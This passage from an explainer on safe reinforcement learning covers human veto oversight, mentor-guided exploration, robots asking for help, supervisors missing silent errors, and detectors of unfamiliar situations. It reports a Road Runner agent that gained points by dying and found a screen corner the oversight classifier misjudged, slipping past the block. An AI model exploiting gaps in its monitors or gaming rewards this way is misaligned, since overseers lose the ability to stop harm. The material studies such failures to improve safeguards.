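Saunders and colleagues compared HIRL with agents that received a penalty for each catastrophe but were free to cause it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score any agent achieved, so no agent could gain overall by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

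In Pong, the cause was the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had found. Once the agent stays away from the forbidden zone, it stops receiving penalties, and its policy can drift back towards entering it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although "catastrophic" here does not refer to irreversible harm.

There was a simpler explanation to rule out. The Pong agent picks its actions at random according to learned probabilities, so it might have entered the zone by chance now and then. To separate the two causes, the researchers took the HIRL agent and counted how many catastrophes per game it attempted before the Blocker stopped it:

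| How the agent picks actions | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued increased the attempts from about one in 83 games to one in 13. If chance had been responsible, the attempts would have become less frequent. Switching learning off reduced them in both rows.

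A designer who stops training once the agent behaves well may still keep an unsafe version, depending on when they stop. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The HIRL agent forgets too, but it relearns when an attempt is blocked and penalised, without causing a catastrophe.

### The corner that the Blocker misread

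Road Runner was harder because the agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the unfamiliar second level. Agents in earlier work had also learned to do this.

The first Road Runner Blocker kept the death rate very low for most of training, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. On video, the researchers saw the agent run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. That position looks unlike any other in the game, so the Blocker had presumably failed to recognise it as dangerous.

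The agent found this corner by exploring at random, without needing to know anything about the Blocker. One of the deaths that the Blocker let through earned extra points, so training reinforced it. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong but a person would not.

Human labelling errors were partly to blame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. The death rate fell from an average of 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

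### What a person's time costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend watching as

time = (time per label) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation. The agent attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples of these attempts. The person therefore had to spend about 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours, overseeing the agent.

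The second factor, the number of observations per catastrophe, grows as the agent improves. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen and attempted only about one catastrophe in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or 333 eight-hour shifts. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise, at least if supervision has to produce training data.

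An agent can also take a long time to reach a rare catastrophe. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, it might need 100 million frames to visit every room that has a ledge to fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

They suggest several ways to reduce the human time required. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, to supply the examples sooner. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in a region where the Blocker has already proved reliable. But a program would then have to decide when to call the person back, and it must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

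### Catastrophes that a person can still stop

In all three games tested, the agent could avoid catastrophes at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. The overseer only had to see that a catastrophe was imminent and choose an action that averted it, which didn't require being good at the game. Preventing the loss of a point in Pong would take more skill, because the decisive mistake may happen hundreds of frames earlier and the overseer would have to understand the game well enough to spot it at the time.

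In the earlier loading dock example, an order to brake saves the robot when it is 4 metres from the edge but comes too late at 2 metres, although nothing has gone wrong yet. A person who waits for visible danger will step in too late, and stepping in earlier requires the kind of foresight that the reachability calculation provides. Driving involves both kinds of catastrophe, and Saunders and colleagues expect HIRL to help more with the avoidable kind.

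### Why an explorer needs a mentor

Designers can build an agent that acts alone but asks a mentor when it doesn't know what to do, so no one has to watch every step. The mentor can be a person or a trusted policy. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a theoretical reason why an agent in a dangerous environment needs a mentor.

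They study asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no action there would help. The theorem shows that even this requirement is dangerous.

Suppose the agent has pressed an unmarked switch ten times without any benefit. Its observations are still consistent with a world in which the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever. If the agent never presses the switch again, it will be far from optimal in that world. To keep its guarantee in every possible world, it has to keep trying everything forever. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most 0.7% after 500. It is certain to be destroyed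 eventually, unless it first loses all opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer harm itself in the real world has lost most of its other abilities too.

The theorem assumes that there is no way to earn nearly maximal rewards forever in the true environment, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. This assumption seems safe for warehouses.

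Cohen and colleagues largely accept the objection that nobody should want a guarantee that covers magic switches. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and sensibly never tested it. They consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring once the risk outweighs the likely benefit. Their result allows for careful learners, but it rules out a learner that starts without knowledge, explores by itself, and is both safe and certain to find the best policy.

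Their own agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor, which can be a person or a policy, choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor does not have to be an expert. In a small simulated environment with traps, Mentee did better than its weak mentor and better than earlier asymptotically optimal agents. But the mentor does have to be safe, because it chooses the agent's actions during exploration.

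The same condition applies if the agent must commit no violations during training. An agent that starts with no knowledge of danger can do this only with a mentor who already avoids violations. The condition is weaker for an agent that already has a good model of its surroundings. For example, the delivery robot can safely test which of two lifts is faster if it has good reason to believe that neither can damage anything.

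Mentee's mentor demonstrates actions, whereas the person in HIRL vetoes the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer the veto if the person can recognise risky actions as they come up, since it interferes less with the agent. In a complex environment, however, a person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions, even if they wouldn't recognise the danger. For example, no courier pushes a trolley backwards down a wet ramp with one brake on. A courier asked to judge this manoeuvre might not notice the danger, but a robot that explores only as the courier does won't attempt it. A mentor can therefore keep an agent safe without being able to recognise everything that is unsafe.

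### Surviving every step

Mentee has to update its beliefs about every possible environment, which no real computer can do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look for guarantees with simpler calculations. In their model, the agent receives a description of its situation at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps is the product

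μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The product of the steps' safety probabilities can be much lower than their average. If every step is 99.9% safe, the average is 99.9%, but the chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The agent never observes these chances, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe has happened. All its information comes from the mentor's answers. As the number of steps grows, Plaut and colleagues want the gap between the mentor's and the agent's overall chances of avoiding catastrophe to shrink to zero, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

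The agent also has to apply an answer to more than one situation. The model assumes that what is safe for the mentor in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x is the current situation, x′ an earlier one, and π(x) the mentor's action in x, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. With L = 0.01 and a distance of 0.5, copying the mentor's earlier action costs at most half a percentage point of safety.

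### When rare questions are enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof uses an environment where the agent learns very little from each answer, such as a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, but knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in the next section. The other action carries a small risk of catastrophe, which is greatest in the middle of the section and averages one in 40,000.

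An agent takes a million steps at random places on this line and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain without an answer. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes at least 450,000 wrong actions. Each one is almost harmless, but the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have survived. As the number of steps grows, the worst case can use more and finer sections, so an agent that asks on an ever smaller share of steps never gets answers for enough of them.

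Rare questions are enough if the mentor follows a simpler rule. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension of the set of rules the mentor might be using. This is the largest number of situations for which those rules can produce every possible combination of answers. The VC dimension is 10,000 in the example with the line, because each section's answer is independent of the others. It is 1 if the mentor only compares the depth of a drop with some limit, because a mentor who refuses a 20-centimetre drop will also refuse a 30-centimetre one. If the VC dimension is finite, the guarantee holds as long as the situations don't cluster too tightly. That condition isn't needed if the rules are simple by a stricter measure.

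The algorithm keeps a weight for each rule the mentor might be following and chooses actions according to these weights. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor a question to correct them. This limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. Before acting, the agent also looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. This limits how much harm a single mistake can do.

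The agent needs to recognise only what is unfamiliar, because the mentor supplies the safe action. When the delivery robot first comes to the loading dock, it may find that the mentor has driven straight on only in flat corridors, which are nothing like the dock, so it asks the mentor what to do. It would also ask in front of an unfamiliar but harmless glass lift. No part of the algorithm estimates danger, so the original objection, that a learner must already be able to recognise what is unsafe, does not apply here.

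But the agent needs a very good measure of how similar two states are. If a stairwell and a dark carpet produce the same camera image, the agent calculates the distance between them as zero. Once the mentor has driven over the carpet, the robot will drive into the stairwell without asking. The similarity assumption fails for this camera, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

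In the 2024 model, each step is assessed in the situation the agent is actually in, and only catastrophes count, so a robot that stayed in the parcel room for ever could meet the standard. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some actions cannot be undone and nobody resets the agent.

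Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows the difficulty. One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so an agent without help has to guess. The measure of success compares the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each is run separately from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell loses reward at every later step. Under asymptotic optimality, the same agent would count as a success, because nothing it does in Hell can change its reward.

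The main result is that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both fall to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. The algorithm needs no new component to achieve this. If it guarantees that the agent's safety shortfalls total at most R over T steps, the agent's total reward is at most (T + 1) × R below the mentor's. With rewards of at most 1 per step, a million steps and R = 0.001, the agent loses at most about 1,000 of a possible million points. Intuitively, an agent that rarely does anything the mentor would consider a mistake ends up in much the same situations as the mentor.

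The number of questions may still be too large for any real mentor. It grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions if n = 1 and about 530,000 if n = 10. Describing a camera image takes thousands of quantities. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably. They also acknowledge that it relies on perfect measurements of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

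### Robots that ask for help

The theory also assumes a mentor who answers at once and always follows the same policy. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) shows that an agent's reward depends heavily on the quality of the advice. The experimenters varied the adviser's uncertainty artificially. With one person's advice on about a tenth of the situations, the agent's total reward was 9,768 when the advice was certain, 3,488 at an uncertainty of 0.6, and 1,126 at 0.8. Without any advice it was 698. In one set of runs with a simulated adviser at an uncertainty of 0.8, the agent earned only 524, less than it did without advice.

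Some designers replace the person with a program. *When to ASK* (2026) describes an agent that estimates its own uncertainty before each action and consults a language model if the estimate is high. The language model is always available, but designers have to establish that its advice is safe.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested requests for help in a study of 20 people, most of them novices. The participants supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check the robot's identifications of objects, so they couldn't watch it constantly. When the robot got stuck, they could place a point on the map for it to walk to.

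Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions. One had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned policy triggered the alerts. The researchers had trained it on 134 simulated runs to predict whether the robot would get any further alone and whether help would improve matters.

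| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by help and progress | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot made requests less often and benefited more from each one. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and participants neither trusted the robot more nor found its alerts more useful.

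The robot in these results is stuck rather than about to do damage, so it can wait 11 seconds for help. A robot rolling towards the loading dock at 1 metre per second would travel 11 metres in that time, so asking for help protects it only if it stops while it waits. Saunders and colleagues suggested a similar approach for unfamiliar actions, in which the program blocks the action and sends it to a person to judge in their own time. Stopping to wait works for a parcel robot in a corridor, but a car on a motorway can't just stop until someone answers.

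The learned policy would also need a different reward before designers could use it for safety. The robot loses a point when it asks, a person intervenes, and the explored area doesn't grow. Suppose the robot asks at the top of a stairwell and the person tells it to stay put. The person has prevented a fall, but the robot still loses a point, so it learns to ask less often in such places.

### How well supervisors notice

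A supervisor who receives no alert has to notice the problem unaided. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers evidence from cues until they have enough to justify stepping in. The person may miss a cue because the interface presents it badly or shows it too briefly.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people miss a fault when nothing draws attention to it. Each of 36 participants supervised an AI agent on six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not prove the code correct.

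Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which there were usable results, or 39%. If a supervisor of the delivery robot did no better, about 12 of its 20 falls per 1,000 short trips would still happen. When participants missed an error, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the error and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. Success rates rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

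A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. When a silent error came directly after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

If the drop is real, it matters a great deal for supervising a careful agent. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. At 0.8 seconds per observation, its overseer would see 22 hours of acceptable behaviour between attempts, whereas the programmers had seen one correct task. In HIRL, a lapse also has lasting effects, because the program labels the action the person failed to block as safe and trains the Blocker on it.

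Programming differs from watching a robot, and laboratory tasks may exaggerate or understate the problem. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do but rarely addressing whether they can do it at each decision. It adds that users often cannot keep up with the demands of overseeing AI agents in real time.

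Companies nevertheless depend on human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. Designers therefore have to measure the review workload directly to know how many supervisors they need, because they can't infer it from the system's accuracy.

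## Detecting unfamiliar situations

The theory of asking for help assumes that an agent can measure exactly how similar its current situation is to earlier ones. Real agents have to estimate this from sensor readings and recordings. Out-of-distribution detection estimates it and raises an alarm when the current situation doesn't resemble the training data. This could stop the delivery robot at the loading dock even if nobody has labelled the dock as unsafe. But the alarm has to sound before the robot reaches the edge, and it can't sound so often that the staff disable it.

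### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Designers use unfamiliarity as a stand-in for danger because detecting it takes less information. A cost function needs labels and a safety critic needs examples of violations, but a detector of unfamiliar situations needs only recordings of ordinary operation, which the company can collect without accidents. The robot's policy, critic and model of its surroundings are also learned from recordings, and nobody has tested them in other conditions, so a low estimate of danger in an unfamiliar place is weak evidence of safety.

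However, the detector can flag harmless things and miss dangerous ones, because it measures only familiarity. If the company installs a glass lift, which the robot has never seen, the detector raises an alarm. It raises no alarm at the stairwell, because the robot has driven past it on a thousand trips and the stairwell appears often in its recordings.

Suppose the robot meets 50 unfamiliar things in its first month at the warehouse, and two of them are dangerous. A perfect detector of unfamiliarity stops the robot at all 50, including the 48 that are harmless. It doesn't prevent falls at the stairwell, because the stairwell is familiar. Designers still need labels, constraints or a shield for the hazards they know about.

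### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

One way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to predict the next observation and compare the prediction with the sensor readings. Danesh and Fern (2021) built an early benchmark for such detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. It covers seven simulated environments and eight kinds of change, such as a drifting sensor, wind and altered gravity. They left out changes that made the agent fail almost at once, because a crash is easy to detect and they wanted to test whether detectors could give a warning before one.

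A prediction-error alarm can't come before the outcome it checks, so if the model predicts 20 steps ahead, the alarm comes at least 20 steps after the change. Shorter predictions allow earlier alarms, but slow sensor drift hardly affects the next reading. Danesh and Fern therefore expected longer predictions to detect drift better, and their results supported this.

Density methods instead estimate how common the current readings were in training. A simple version measures how many standard deviations a reading is from the average. If the delivery robot usually moves at 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, a speed of 1.5 is five standard deviations away. These methods need no prediction, but they can miss a fault in which ordinary readings occur in the wrong order. Density is also hard to estimate for camera images because each one consists of thousands of numbers.

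The third option is to train several neural networks on the same recordings from different starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. The robot can measure disagreement before it acts, because it compares the predictions with each other and not with an outcome. For the same reason, this method can't detect a mistake that all the networks share.

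### Noise and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has too little data (epistemic uncertainty). If the robot's wheels slip unpredictably on a wet corridor floor, it will not be able to predict exactly where it will stop, even after a thousand more trips. At the loading dock, where it has little data, a few recordings could greatly improve its predictions. An alarm for unfamiliarity should respond only to the lack of data, because otherwise it will go off every day in the wet corridor.

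To separate the two, each network in the group predicts a range of outcomes instead of one. The total uncertainty of the combined prediction includes both noise and disagreement. Subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual predictions leaves the part due to disagreement. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a version of this calculation called the Jensen–Rényi divergence. For two networks that predict bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance Δ apart, it simplifies to

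u = −ln[(1 + exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)) / 2].

Suppose two networks predict stopping points 0.5 metres apart. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, as they might on a wet floor, their predictions largely overlap and u is about 0.12. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, as they might on a dry floor, the same gap gives a u of 0.69, close to the maximum for two networks.

### A filter that treats ignorance as failure

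Seo and colleagues use this measure in UNISafe, a safety filter for robots that work from camera images. An alarm alone doesn't tell a robot what to do, so UNISafe also learns a fallback policy. It works as follows:

1. A world model learns from recordings. It compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how actions will change it.
2. A classifier learns to recognise failures, such as a toppled tower, from the latent state. People have to label the failures in the recordings.
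3. A group of five or ten smaller networks also learns to predict the next latent state. Their disagreement is the uncertainty u.
4. A calibration procedure sets a threshold ε on u, using recordings that the models have not seen.
5. The program calculates a safety margin, which is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u is above ε.
6. A learner uses the world model to imagine what would follow different actions. It estimates the reachability value for this margin and learns a fallback policy that keeps the value as high as possible.

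The margin in the fifth step is min{failure margin, κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant and ε is the threshold for u. If the classifier gives a comfortable failure margin of 0.8 but u exceeds the threshold by 0.3, then with κ = 1 the combined margin is −0.3. UNISafe treats this state as a failure and avoids actions that lead there. At run time, the filter lets the robot's usual policy act while the value stays high enough, and otherwise switches to the fallback.

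The uncertainty has to depend on the action as well as the predicted state, because world models can hallucinate. In one example, a model trained without recordings of a car entering a forbidden region predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere on entering it. That place looked normal, so a detector that checked only the predicted state would have missed the error. When Seo and colleagues tested such a detector in a similar task, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% when it used UNISafe's own measure.

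### Simulations and a real Jenga tower

UNISafe helped more when the recordings contained fewer examples of danger. In another driving task, a car had to avoid an obstacle, and the recordings contained 1,000 careful runs and a varying number of random ones. With 50 random runs, UNISafe was 93% accurate at classifying states, with safe and unsafe states weighted equally. LatentSafe, a filter that recognised only known failures, was 84% accurate. With 500 random runs, both were 97% accurate, so treating unfamiliarity as failure no longer helped.

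In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Steps on which the filter acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, noise not separated out | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

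UNISafe halved the failure rate but still failed on one run in five. When noise was not separated out (last row), the filter failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also tried a penalty, training an agent on the recordings to maximise its reward minus 0.5 times the uncertainty. The agent failed on 63% of runs in the standard version of the task and on 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding the UNISafe filter to the same agent reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. A high enough reward can outweigh such a penalty, as it can with intrinsic fear.

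In the hardware test, a robot arm pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. The 720 training recordings included 90 failures, which covered only a small share of the ways a tower can fall. The researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. Because every sequence had originally ended in a collapse, the replays don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt safe actions.

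When the researchers made a harmless change to the colour of the Jenga robot's target block, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the robot continued, but the filter halted it when they changed the scene much more. This suggests that UNISafe reacts to a change only if it makes the system's networks disagree.

### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

UNISafe's threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to limit how often a certain kind of error occurs. For the Jenga robot, the researchers set aside 30 recorded runs. They found the level of uncertainty that each run exceeded on about 10% of its steps, and took the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold. If a new run comes from the same source as the recordings, there is at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of its steps exceed the threshold.

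The 90% is an average over the sets of 30 runs that the researchers might have collected. With so few runs, the true figure varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

More importantly, the guarantee applies only to familiar runs, so it limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the filter will catch an unfamiliar hazard. A detector that gives every situation the same score would satisfy the guarantee, because no score would exceed the threshold, but it would never raise an alarm at the loading dock. A guarantee about missed hazards would require examples of the unfamiliar situations, which by definition the designers don't have.

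Seo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and name others. The world model can be wrong even in familiar conditions, and the filter assumes the robot starts in a safe, familiar state. They don't claim the complete system prevents every failure.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

In *When World Models Lie* (September 2026), Cao and Bansal found a case where UNISafe's alarm did not go off. They trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the old speed, so their predictions still agreed. Their disagreement was no higher inside the slippery area than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

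Their own filter measures how wrong the world model has recently been. After every action, it compares the latent state the model predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. It then draws a circle around the next prediction, wide enough to cover most of the errors so far, and searches the circle for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the fallback policy takes over.

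For example, suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that it will stop 1 metre before the edge of the dock. If recent predictions were accurate to within 0.2 metres, the robot will at worst stop 0.8 metres before the edge, so it may continue. If a wet floor has made recent predictions wrong by 1.5 metres, the robot could stop half a metre past the edge, so it has to brake now.

The circle starts at a maximum width that the designers calibrate beforehand, and its width then adapts during the run. In the experiments, the target coverage is 80% of errors. An error outside the circle raises the target from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors, and each error inside lowers it by one point. The circle therefore widens faster than it narrows, which keeps the filter conservative for a while after a large error.

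Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Across 480 replays, they compared it with UNISafe, LatentSafe and another adaptive filter. When the throw was suddenly more forceful, both their filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures. When the camera images reached the model ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as theirs. Cao and Bansal suspect that the late images still looked familiar, so UNISafe's networks disagreed little.

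In a simulated task with a vase and a shelf, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate after changes to the world model's timing or observations, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and retreated repeatedly without completing the task. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more runs because it becomes more cautious in unfamiliar places only if predictions there turn out to be wrong.

The filter can therefore react only after an error has occurred. On a slippery floor, the robot may get several small errors as warning, but if its first wrong prediction is that there is floor beyond the dock, the warning comes too late. The statistical guarantee is also weak. With the settings for the real arm, it allows errors to fall outside the circle on up to 45% of the steps in a run, plus 17 more steps. For a ten-second run, that comes to about 56% of steps, and even this limit holds with a probability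 of only 75%. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter changes what the robot does.

### Faults that build up slowly

Many real faults are small at every step but persist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dust on a camera lens, which causes the same kind of error in successive readings. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used noise that was independent from step to step, or constant changes such as different gravity.

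In one study, agents trained with independent noise then faced noise that was correlated over time but no stronger. PEDM, a leading prediction-error detector, barely distinguished the two. Its average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

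Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics over the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring readings, and measures how unusual they are. It adds up how far each score is above the normal average, resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit. Suppose scores normally average 1, a smudge raises the average to 1.5, and an alarm for single scores is set at 3. The smudge may never trigger that alarm, but the sum grows by 0.5 a step on average, so it reaches a limit of 10 after about 20 steps.

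DEXTER took 8 to 12 steps to detect strong correlated noise in Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum, while PEDM took at least 170, even with the same adding-up rule. But PEDM took about one step to detect a strong outside force on the cart in Cart-Pole, which DEXTER typically didn't detect within the 200-step run. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

### What eight detectors caught and missed

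Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault. A trained agent flew a simulated lunar lander, and each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step run. The detectors included PEDM, a density estimate, disagreement between networks, and a time-series method similar in approach to DEXTER. This table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault:

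| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average steps until alarm | Normal steps flagged if 95% of abnormal steps are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time series | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Sensors dropping out | Time series | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time series | 0.999 | 0 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Engine stuck on one command | Density | 0.919 | 45 | 51% |
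| Movements enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 | 17% |
| Movements gradually enlarged | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 | 49% |
| Late observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 | 85% |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 | 88% |

Faults that made the readings look strange were easy to catch. Late observations were hard to catch, as they had been for the robot with the tomato, because each reading is one the agent might normally see. The hardest fault changed the lander's movement only after one particular command. PEDM's average delay of 334 steps for this fault means that it never raised an alarm before the run ended.

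A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. PEDM distinguished enlarged movements from normal ones fairly well, but took nearly 300 steps to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal step in a separate set of recordings. The time-series method had a slightly lower AUROC for this fault, 0.899, but raised an alarm after 27 steps. For the hardest fault, the quickest detector took 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.47, so its alarms were probably mostly unrelated to the fault.

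Detection also depends on the fault's size. In this test, the lander's movements were 2.2 times their normal size. When they were 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC fell to 0.608.

One detector's scores rose towards the end of every run, even when nothing was wrong. The faults also came late, so the detector had a misleadingly high AUROC of 0.901 when late steps were compared with early ones. The AUROC fell to 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared faulty steps with normal steps from the same point in a run.

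The benchmark covers one environment and one trained agent, with only eight numbers in each observation. The detectors would probably rank differently on camera images. The benchmark also measures whether a detector flags a change, not whether the change would have caused a crash.

### The alarm budget

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if the robot makes many decisions. At 10 decisions a second, a detector that flags 1% of normal steps raises a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. Over an eight-hour shift, the robot makes 288,000 decisions and the detector raises about 2,880 false alarms. To average one false alarm per shift, the rate would have to be 1 in 288,000, or about 0.00035%.

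Designers therefore need to convert published error rates into alarms over time before they can judge them. DEXTER's target was a false alarm in 1% of runs, and most runs lasted about 200 steps. At 10 decisions a second, an eight-hour shift is as long as 1,440 such runs, so the target would allow about 14 false alarms per shift. UNISafe's Jenga threshold may flag 10% of the steps in a familiar run, or one a second at the same decision rate. That frequency is acceptable for a filter that briefly corrects a movement, but too high for an alarm that calls a person.

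Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes detection later or less likely, as PEDM's delays on the lunar lander show. Seo and colleagues also tried a stricter calibration that required every step of a familiar run to stay below the threshold, but this raised the threshold so much that the filter missed too many unfamiliar situations.

A very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data to verify. With conformal prediction, a rate of 1 in 288,000 needs at least 287,999 independent examples of normal decisions. One recorded shift contains about that many decisions, but neighbouring ones are far from independent. Designers could calibrate on whole shifts instead. To ensure that at most 10% of normal shifts contain a false alarm, they need at least nine recorded shifts, and for 1% they need at least 99. The lighting, floor and traffic during those shifts must be typical of later shifts.

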